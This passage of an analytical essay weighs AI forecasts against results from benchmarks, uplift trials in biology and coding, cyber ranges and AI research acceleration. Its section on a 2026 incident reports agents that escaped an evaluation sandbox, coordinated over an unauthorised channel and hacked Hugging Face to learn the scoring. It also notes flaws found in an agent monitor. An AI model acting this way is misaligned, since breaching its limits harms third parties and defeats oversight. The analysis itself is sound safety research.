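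His second explanation is that he misread the scale. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark may be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out both ends of the scale. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% over 2025. Repeating that rise in percentage points would give 79% by the end of 2026, but repeating it in log-odds would give 96%, much closer to what happened. The log-odds estimate depends heavily on the starting point, since counting from o3's 24% instead of 2% would give only 60%.

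The size of an error therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale, but the differences between domains remain. In log-odds, the gains in the AI Digest survey were 193% of the expected amount for Cybench, 137% for OSWorld, 104% for FrontierMath and 48% for SWE-bench, a slightly wider spread than on the previous scale.

The choice of questions is harder to dismiss. Forecasting projects need questions that resolve cleanly within a year or two, which favours benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where Toner would expect the fastest progress. None of the forecasts in the table is about robots or laboratory work. Selection can also bias the results in the other direction. Because AI Forecast Ledger covers bold public claims, its readers would conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, while readers of LEAP would conclude that people underestimate it.

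People used AI at work more than most forecasters expected, and companies' spending on it grew faster than expected, but the effect on the whole economy was small. Adoption may still have been too slow for high scores to change employment, or AI may have been doing many separate tasks without being able to do the rest of most jobs. National figures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

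### Almost no one has scored a forecast of harm

None of these projects has resolved a forecast that gave a date and a probability for damage caused by AI. The AI questions resolved so far in the 2022 tournament were about progress. Other questions covered rare events, such as the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Those events didn't happen, but that is weak evidence about whether a low probability was right. The tournament's organisers also found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risk, so a good record on benchmark questions isn't yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of danger.

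The AI Digest survey came closest. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would too, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

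These ratings describe what a model might enable, so they can change without anyone being harmed. Respondents thought a high biological rating was less likely than not, and OpenAI declared one within the year. The threshold includes helping a person with basic training create a weapon, which is a conjunctive threat, so the result is evidence against the direction hypothesis, though weaker than it first seems. When OpenAI first applied the high rating, in July 2025, it did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help.

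Less formal predictions of harm are hard to score. Second Thoughts, discussing *AI 2027*, quotes one of its authors as conceding that "AI propaganda hasn’t been as effective as feared". Mass persuasion is a disjunctive danger, so under the direction hypothesis it should arrive sooner than forecast. But nobody can say how wrong the original fear was, because it had no date or measure of effectiveness attached.

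## Experiments with people: does a high test score turn into real-world ability?

Few forecasts of harm are precise enough to score, but many assume that a model with high marks on expert tests will make its users much better at the work those tests describe. Experiments can test this assumption. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who may use AI, so a large difference between the groups' results probably comes from the AI. This difference is called the *uplift*. A trial can show whether the peak ability measured by a benchmark helps people complete a whole chain of work, in which they have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do whatever the model can't.

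### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a trial of this kind. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, Mollick and their colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe, which the researchers judged to be inside the frontier of what GPT-4 could do. In this group, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher.

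The other half advised a company on which of its brands to back. The researchers designed this case to lie outside the frontier. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. The consultants who had taken a short lesson in using the model did worst.

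The trial can't show how often AI misleads skilled people at work, because the researchers deliberately picked a task that GPT-4 would fail. Other experiments have confirmed the gains more clearly than the loss. Gans cites one in which ChatGPT made professionals faster and better at writing, and another in which an AI assistant helped customer-support staff by amounts that varied widely between workers and problems. Neither experiment used a task chosen to make the AI fail. Gans expects losses wherever users know only a tool's average quality, because they will give it some tasks it does badly and do some themselves that it does well.

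### Experienced programmers

A trial by METR found a sharper mismatch between expectation and result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%.

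These models already did well on programming tests. But the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Earlier experiments with small, self-contained jobs found that AI made programmers faster. In one, developers using AI wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. That task probably resembled much of what the models had seen in training.

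METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. METR (2026) estimates that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), while the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and the real saving was probably larger.

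The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also thought that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and varying only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help people more, at least on a task where success is easily measured by timing a program. But the pilot used only one task, and nobody worked without AI, so it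 doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it.

Faster individual work also doesn't mean that a firm produces proportionately more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers wrote more code, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed correction. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other differences between the firms could have affected the result, but weak-link models in economics would predict it.

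### Biology on paper

Researchers have tested parts of one conjunctive threat, a novice's attempt to make a biological weapon, more thoroughly than parts of any other. Models passed human experts on the relevant knowledge some time ago. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, covers models that AISI had tested and that were released up to October 2025. On questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs.

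If these scores carried over to the people using the models, a novice with a chatbot should be able to plan and work roughly like an expert. RAND, an American research organisation, published an early test of the planning part in January 2024. About a dozen small teams, role-playing as attackers, spent seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot from 2023. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and because the chatbots were from 2023, it is weak evidence about today's models.

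By 2025 AI was clearly helping with written work. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology experiment. AI multiplied their odds of producing feasible instructions by 4.7 (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with using the internet alone. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

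In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of digital biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with several models from 2025, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts without it 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three sets with expert scores.

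Novices using AI also generally scored lower than the best model working alone. On a molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On a broader set of laboratory questions, the model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam were an exception, with novices scoring 27.8% and the model 21.1%. Most of the tests also had fewer participants than the total suggests. Ten people, alternating between having AI and not having it, did all the written and multiple-choice tests, while each of the other 47 typically did a single programming task.

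### Biology in the laboratory

The most important trial tested people in the laboratory rather than on paper. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to a group with only the internet.

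Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or it could have more than doubled it.

| Trial | People | AI models | What they had to do | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
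|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | About a dozen teams | 2023 | Write an attack plan | No significant difference |
| AISI | – | Up to October 2025 | Write feasible instructions | Odds 4.7 times as high (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | 2025 | Answer questions and solve digital problems | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 | Complete three laboratory tasks | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |

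The AI group did better on parts of the work. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62).

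When a project requires several tasks, helping people with one of them can do little to help them complete the whole project. In the AI group, 53 people kept their cells alive, 12 assembled the right DNA and only four completed all three core tasks. Even if AI had helped everyone keep their cells alive, most of the group would still have failed to assemble the DNA.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues went through the participants' notebooks and AI conversations in November 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they attribute much of the novices' failure to choosing the wrong materials rather than to poor lab skills. Before doing the DNA task, participants chose their materials on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 made choices that could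 have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. This is an upper estimate, because people who chose badly might also have been worse at the bench.

The models often gave bad advice about this choice, although it depended only on information and they had outscored experts on questions about similar work. The cell task, which many people think requires a mentor and a practised eye, was easier than expected even without AI. The experiment therefore only partly supports Moravec's distinction between thinking and handling things, because the models' shortcomings were partly in thinking.

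Participants who used AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Forecasts of uplift

The laboratory trial also offers a rare chance to check a forecast about a danger that requires success at several tasks. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The developers and experts in METR's first trial also greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

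These forecasts were about tools that people already had or were about to get, so misjudging the pace of progress can't explain the errors. In the same period, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The direction hypothesis predicts roughly this combination, in which forecasters underestimate models' scores but overestimate how well people will do with the models, when progress is also faster than expected.

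However, forecasters also overestimated the internet group, so part of the laboratory error had nothing to do with AI. They expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's wide interval. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects across social science. A fairer test would ask the same people to forecast the uplift on single steps and on whole chains. If they were too optimistic only about the chains, uneven ability would explain the error much better than ordinary optimism.

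### Is the gap closing with newer models?

Some of the gap has probably closed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025 and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no figures, and heavy users may simply have been more determined. In Hong's trial, heavier use didn't predict success.

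Other results suggest that new weak links appear after old ones are removed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it. The scores may understate the agents' ability a little, because the criteria reward agreement with one laboratory's decisions and other choices might sometimes have been just as good.

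Older tests may be part of the problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that many benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and blurry pictures, so a model that does well on published figures could do badly on what a novice would show it. Working scientists report a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

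The gap between test scores and real-world ability may always have been smaller for experts than for novices. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The team already had the laboratory, the training and the judgement to discard bad designs, so it needed AI only to generate them. There was no comparison group, but the contrast with the novices fits the view that uplift depends on the skills and resources people already have.

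### Reasons the trials may understate the danger

Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and the detailed study of what the models had got wrong came nine months after that. By then several generations of models had replaced the ones in the trial. METR (2026) reports that the experiment cost $1.9 million, comparable to some large biology benchmarks, and took four people more than a year, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, recommends repeating such studies regularly. Until someone does, a null result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

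Novices might also improve with practice. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Zhang's results suggest there was a lot of room for improvement, since models on their own often beat the people they were helping. Trusting AI more would have helped on Zhang's tests, where the models were usually better than the novices, but it would have hurt the consultants whose case was outside the frontier.

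The small number of successes is a more serious limitation. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result therefore rules out the dramatic improvement that some people feared, but not a moderate one.

Moderate improvements at each step of a plot can compound into a large overall improvement. Suppose a plot has three independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success, and AI raises each chance by a factor of 1.42, to about 28%. The chance of completing all three rises from 0.8% to about 2.3%, nearly three times as high, although failure is still by far the most likely outcome. The trial shows no sign of such a large effect, but real plots have more steps than the trial did. In Hong and colleagues' model,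 the improvement for the whole core sequence is 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Even a small uplift could matter if enough people try. If 10,000 people each made one attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to work, that chance would rise to about 75%, and if AI also persuaded twice as many people to try, to about 94%. These figures are invented, and the number of people willing to attempt mass murder with a pathogen is presumably far smaller than 10,000. But the AI group in the trial did start more of the tasks, so AI may also encourage people to begin, an effect that a completion rate doesn't measure.

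In other ways the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants were paid for every hour and had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. They didn't have to buy anything suspicious, hide what they were doing or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. An attacker might be more determined than a paid student, but would face all of those extra requirements. We can infer very little about AI's ability to help with most of them from its score on a virology test.

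## Systems at work: cyber attack and AI research as two test cases

The biology trials measured what people could do with AI's help. In 2026 evaluators could also watch AI systems do risky work largely by themselves in two fields, cyber attack and AI research, where the direction hypothesis implies opposite forecasting errors. If the hypothesis is right, forecasters will have expected AI to break into computers too late, because that might require only one strong ability. They will have expected it to automate AI research too early, because that work requires coding, experimental skill and judgement about what to study.

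### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

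A real attack chains many such steps, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

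When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a model that finishes three times in ten would need to be 96.3% reliable at each step. In May The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten, which would require 98.4% reliability per step on the same assumption. A gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the success rate. The assumption is crude, because a model can retry a failed step, but the calculation illustrates how the ability to carry out whole attacks can seem to appear suddenly while the underlying skills improve gradually. The newer version also completed AISI's other early range, where the first version had got stuck.

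AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. A model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

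| Model | Range | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

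*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed, since a true success rate of 75% could produce the same result by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the difference between the two models is too large to be chance.

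AISI also observed behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Hacking at this level therefore combines software knowledge, experimental reasoning and persistence over many hours. In the five-ability model, the dates on which AI gained these skills seem to have been highly correlated, so needing all of them caused little delay.

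### What the tests left out

Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its computers, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to alarms. The Last Ones was easier still, because a model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore measured whether a model could get through defences, but hardly measured whether it could avoid being caught.

Other evidence suggests that evasion is a weak point. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, scored hacking skills separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every challenge in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Evasion, the skill that AISI's range tested least, therefore barely improved between a model that always failed the range and one that always passed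 it. Toner expects AI to struggle against opponents who adapt, and evasion is the part of hacking that depends most on an opponent.

How much this protects a real organisation depends on how well its defenders monitor for attacks. An attacker who can accept being caught most of the time may need little skill at evasion. At the median cost of $168 a run, $1 million of model usage would pay for almost 6,000 runs. A spy who has to stay inside one well-guarded network for months would need much more skill at evasion.

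Several other conditions made the range easier than intended. AISI turned off one of Windows's stronger protections because it worked badly inside a simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old forgotten machines. It is hard to say whether this made the range easier or harder to attack than a real network, since careless users and forgotten machines often give attackers an easy way in.

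An attacker might achieve better results than AISI, which used no human helper and says that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve performance. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results describe the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

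Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The results probably differ because the two groups define "hardened" differently and because Zero Energy's defences had gaps. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar gap on a test called ExploitBench, where the model scored 100% on the original version and 39% on one rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. As in other fields, a saturated test overstates how close a model is to mastering the work.

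### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack the company. METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

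AISI told its models to attack, so its test ranges could show only their ability. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose the target themselves while pursuing a goal that their developer had set. This is a mild form of the harmful propensity that the *International AI Safety Report* lists alongside capability. The agents also worked as a group, so they could make up for some of one another's weaknesses.

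They didn't need the most advanced hacking skills available that year. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, and the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below its highest category of cyber risk. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

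Human oversight was also weaker than it looked, which matters because a low score for evasion gives little reassurance if the monitoring is easy to evade. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems.

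Still, the agents were a long way from a takeover. OpenAI provided their computers and initial access and paid their running costs. They didn't have to earn money, hide for months or survive a determined attempt to shut them down. The case shows that loss of control can happen on a small scale well before AI has every ability that the takeover scenarios require. It doesn't show how often this happens, because we would also need to know how many similar evaluations had agents that stayed within their limits.

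### What people had expected, and when

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer", but the two Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AI models went from first completing an attack on a weak network to repeatedly succeeding against a strong one in less than eight months, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls a rapid advance. In May, AISI's results were already so far from the earlier trend that The Decoder thought reliable forecasting was becoming doubtful.

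These misses are in the same direction as the Cybench miss in the AI Digest survey, but they are weaker evidence because AISI never published a date that anyone could score.

Safety frameworks set conditions rather than dates, so they can't be early or late as forecasts can. But OpenAI's rating for cyber risk rose quickly, from low at the start of 2025 to Critical, the top level, for GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. A model is rated Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support the rating, and Zero Energy is closest to the second condition.

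Warnings about actual attacks are easier to check. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The harm didn't appear at first. In September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 3 November Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, said much the same about exploitation.

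*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Incident reports take time to arrive, so the two statements may differ because the later one drew on more reports from the same autumn. The Five Eyes warning of "months" now looks about right, at least for the start of the rise.

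The NCSC says the attackers combined existing hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Their AI could not have defeated Zero Energy, but it made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is a clear example of the disjunctive case, since people supplied the aims and much of the equipment, and many targets had neglected basic precautions. A forecaster who assumed AI must first master every step of an attack on a strong network would have expected this harm later than it came.

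Narayanan's point that defenders can automate the search for flaws has also held up. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But each organisation still has to install the fixes without breaking anything. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects attacks to grow.

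### Before general competence, or along with it?

AI systems have improved at hacking alongside other skills. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the games of ARC-AGI-3, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In AISI's tests in the spring, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, soon after Mythos Preview, a rival company's model, had done so in three. Two companies would be unlikely to reach the same point within weeks if each had needed a separate breakthrough in hacking. AISI warned, according to gentic.news, that cyber abilities were emerging from general improvements in AI.

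But these "general improvements" were narrower than the phrase suggests. The model that solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs met a professional's standard on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Hacking improved alongside mathematics, coding and puzzle-solving, where a computer can check the result, and well before ordinary professional work. A forecaster who expected dangerous hacking soon after strong coding, as the Astral Codex Ten post on *AI 2027* did, would have been about right, while one who expected it only from a system that could do most office jobs would have been badly wrong.

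These observations fit Toner's account better than a simple count of the abilities a task requires. An attack on a hardened network needs many steps and several skills, yet AI mastered it early because success was easy to check and developers had strong commercial reasons to train the underlying coding skills.

### Two companies, two accounts of the pace of research

AI research is harder to observe, because the work happens inside companies and the results are trade secrets. METR has observed it more closely than any other outsider. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal figures for benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

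METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this mainly on how quickly scores rose in each period on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Comparison | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
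| The same data, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own figures indicate, which would make the recent speed-up smaller. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case benchmark scores are a better guide to its progress than to theirs.

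METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Measuring AI's share directly would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI, and there is no equivalent company working without AI to compare it with. METR's first trial with programmers did have a comparison group, and it found that the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. Eleven weeks of interviews and internal charts can't rule out a similar error.

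Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so how far the finding extends to more complex work is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

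Google DeepMind gave a very different account. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an article by the news site Decrypt. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

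The two accounts agree on how much AI could do alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI at Anthropic could not yet make major advances in the central parts of model training without human help, though researchers there saw "signs of life". The accounts differ on how much this partial help speeds up the work. The companies may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things, and an observer can't separate these explanations with only two companies and no common measure. DeepMind's position also became less clear when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, in an interview that The News International reported in November, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

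Companies' warning systems had trouble with partial automation too. In May METR (2026) objected that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of the work. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company whose safety case depends on AI still lacking some necessary ability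 will tend to notice an acceleration late.

### Fast experiments and slow judgement

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and published the results in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

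On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That last fault is the most serious for automation, because a system that can't recognise better work can't improve its own by comparison. The tests come from one organisation with its own idea of good research, so another organisation might have accepted some of the same work. But the results resemble what *LabBench* found in biology, where agents were good at interpreting old experiments but bad at choosing new ones.

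Research can accelerate a great deal in spite of such faults. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go on writing code and running experiments and 20 on judgement: choosing the question, spotting a misleading result, deciding what to try next. If AI speeds up only the first part by a factor *s*, the project takes

80/*s* + 20 hours.

Research doubles in speed when the total falls to 50 hours, which requires *s* to be only about 2.7 and no improvement in judgement. At *s* = 4 the project takes 40 hours, half of them spent on judgement, which is the main limit from then on. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 cuts the total only from 28 hours to 20.8, and faster coding can never bring it below 20. These numbers are invented, and the point at which judgement becomes the main limit depends on how the original time is split between coding and judgement. If judgement took half the original time,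 it would be the main limit from the start, and research could never go more than twice as fast.

Cheap experiments can also replace some judgement. A good researcher might pick an idea that works one time in three, and a poor one only one time in ten. If the poor researcher makes five independent attempts for each one the good researcher makes, the chance that at least one of the five works is 41%, compared with 33% for the good researcher's single attempt. Many ideas in AI research can be tested this way because an automatic score shows which attempt was best. The method fails where nobody has a reliable score or where each attempt is very expensive. A company can test a thousand small changes to a training program in a week, but it can't train a thousand full-size models to find out which plan was best.

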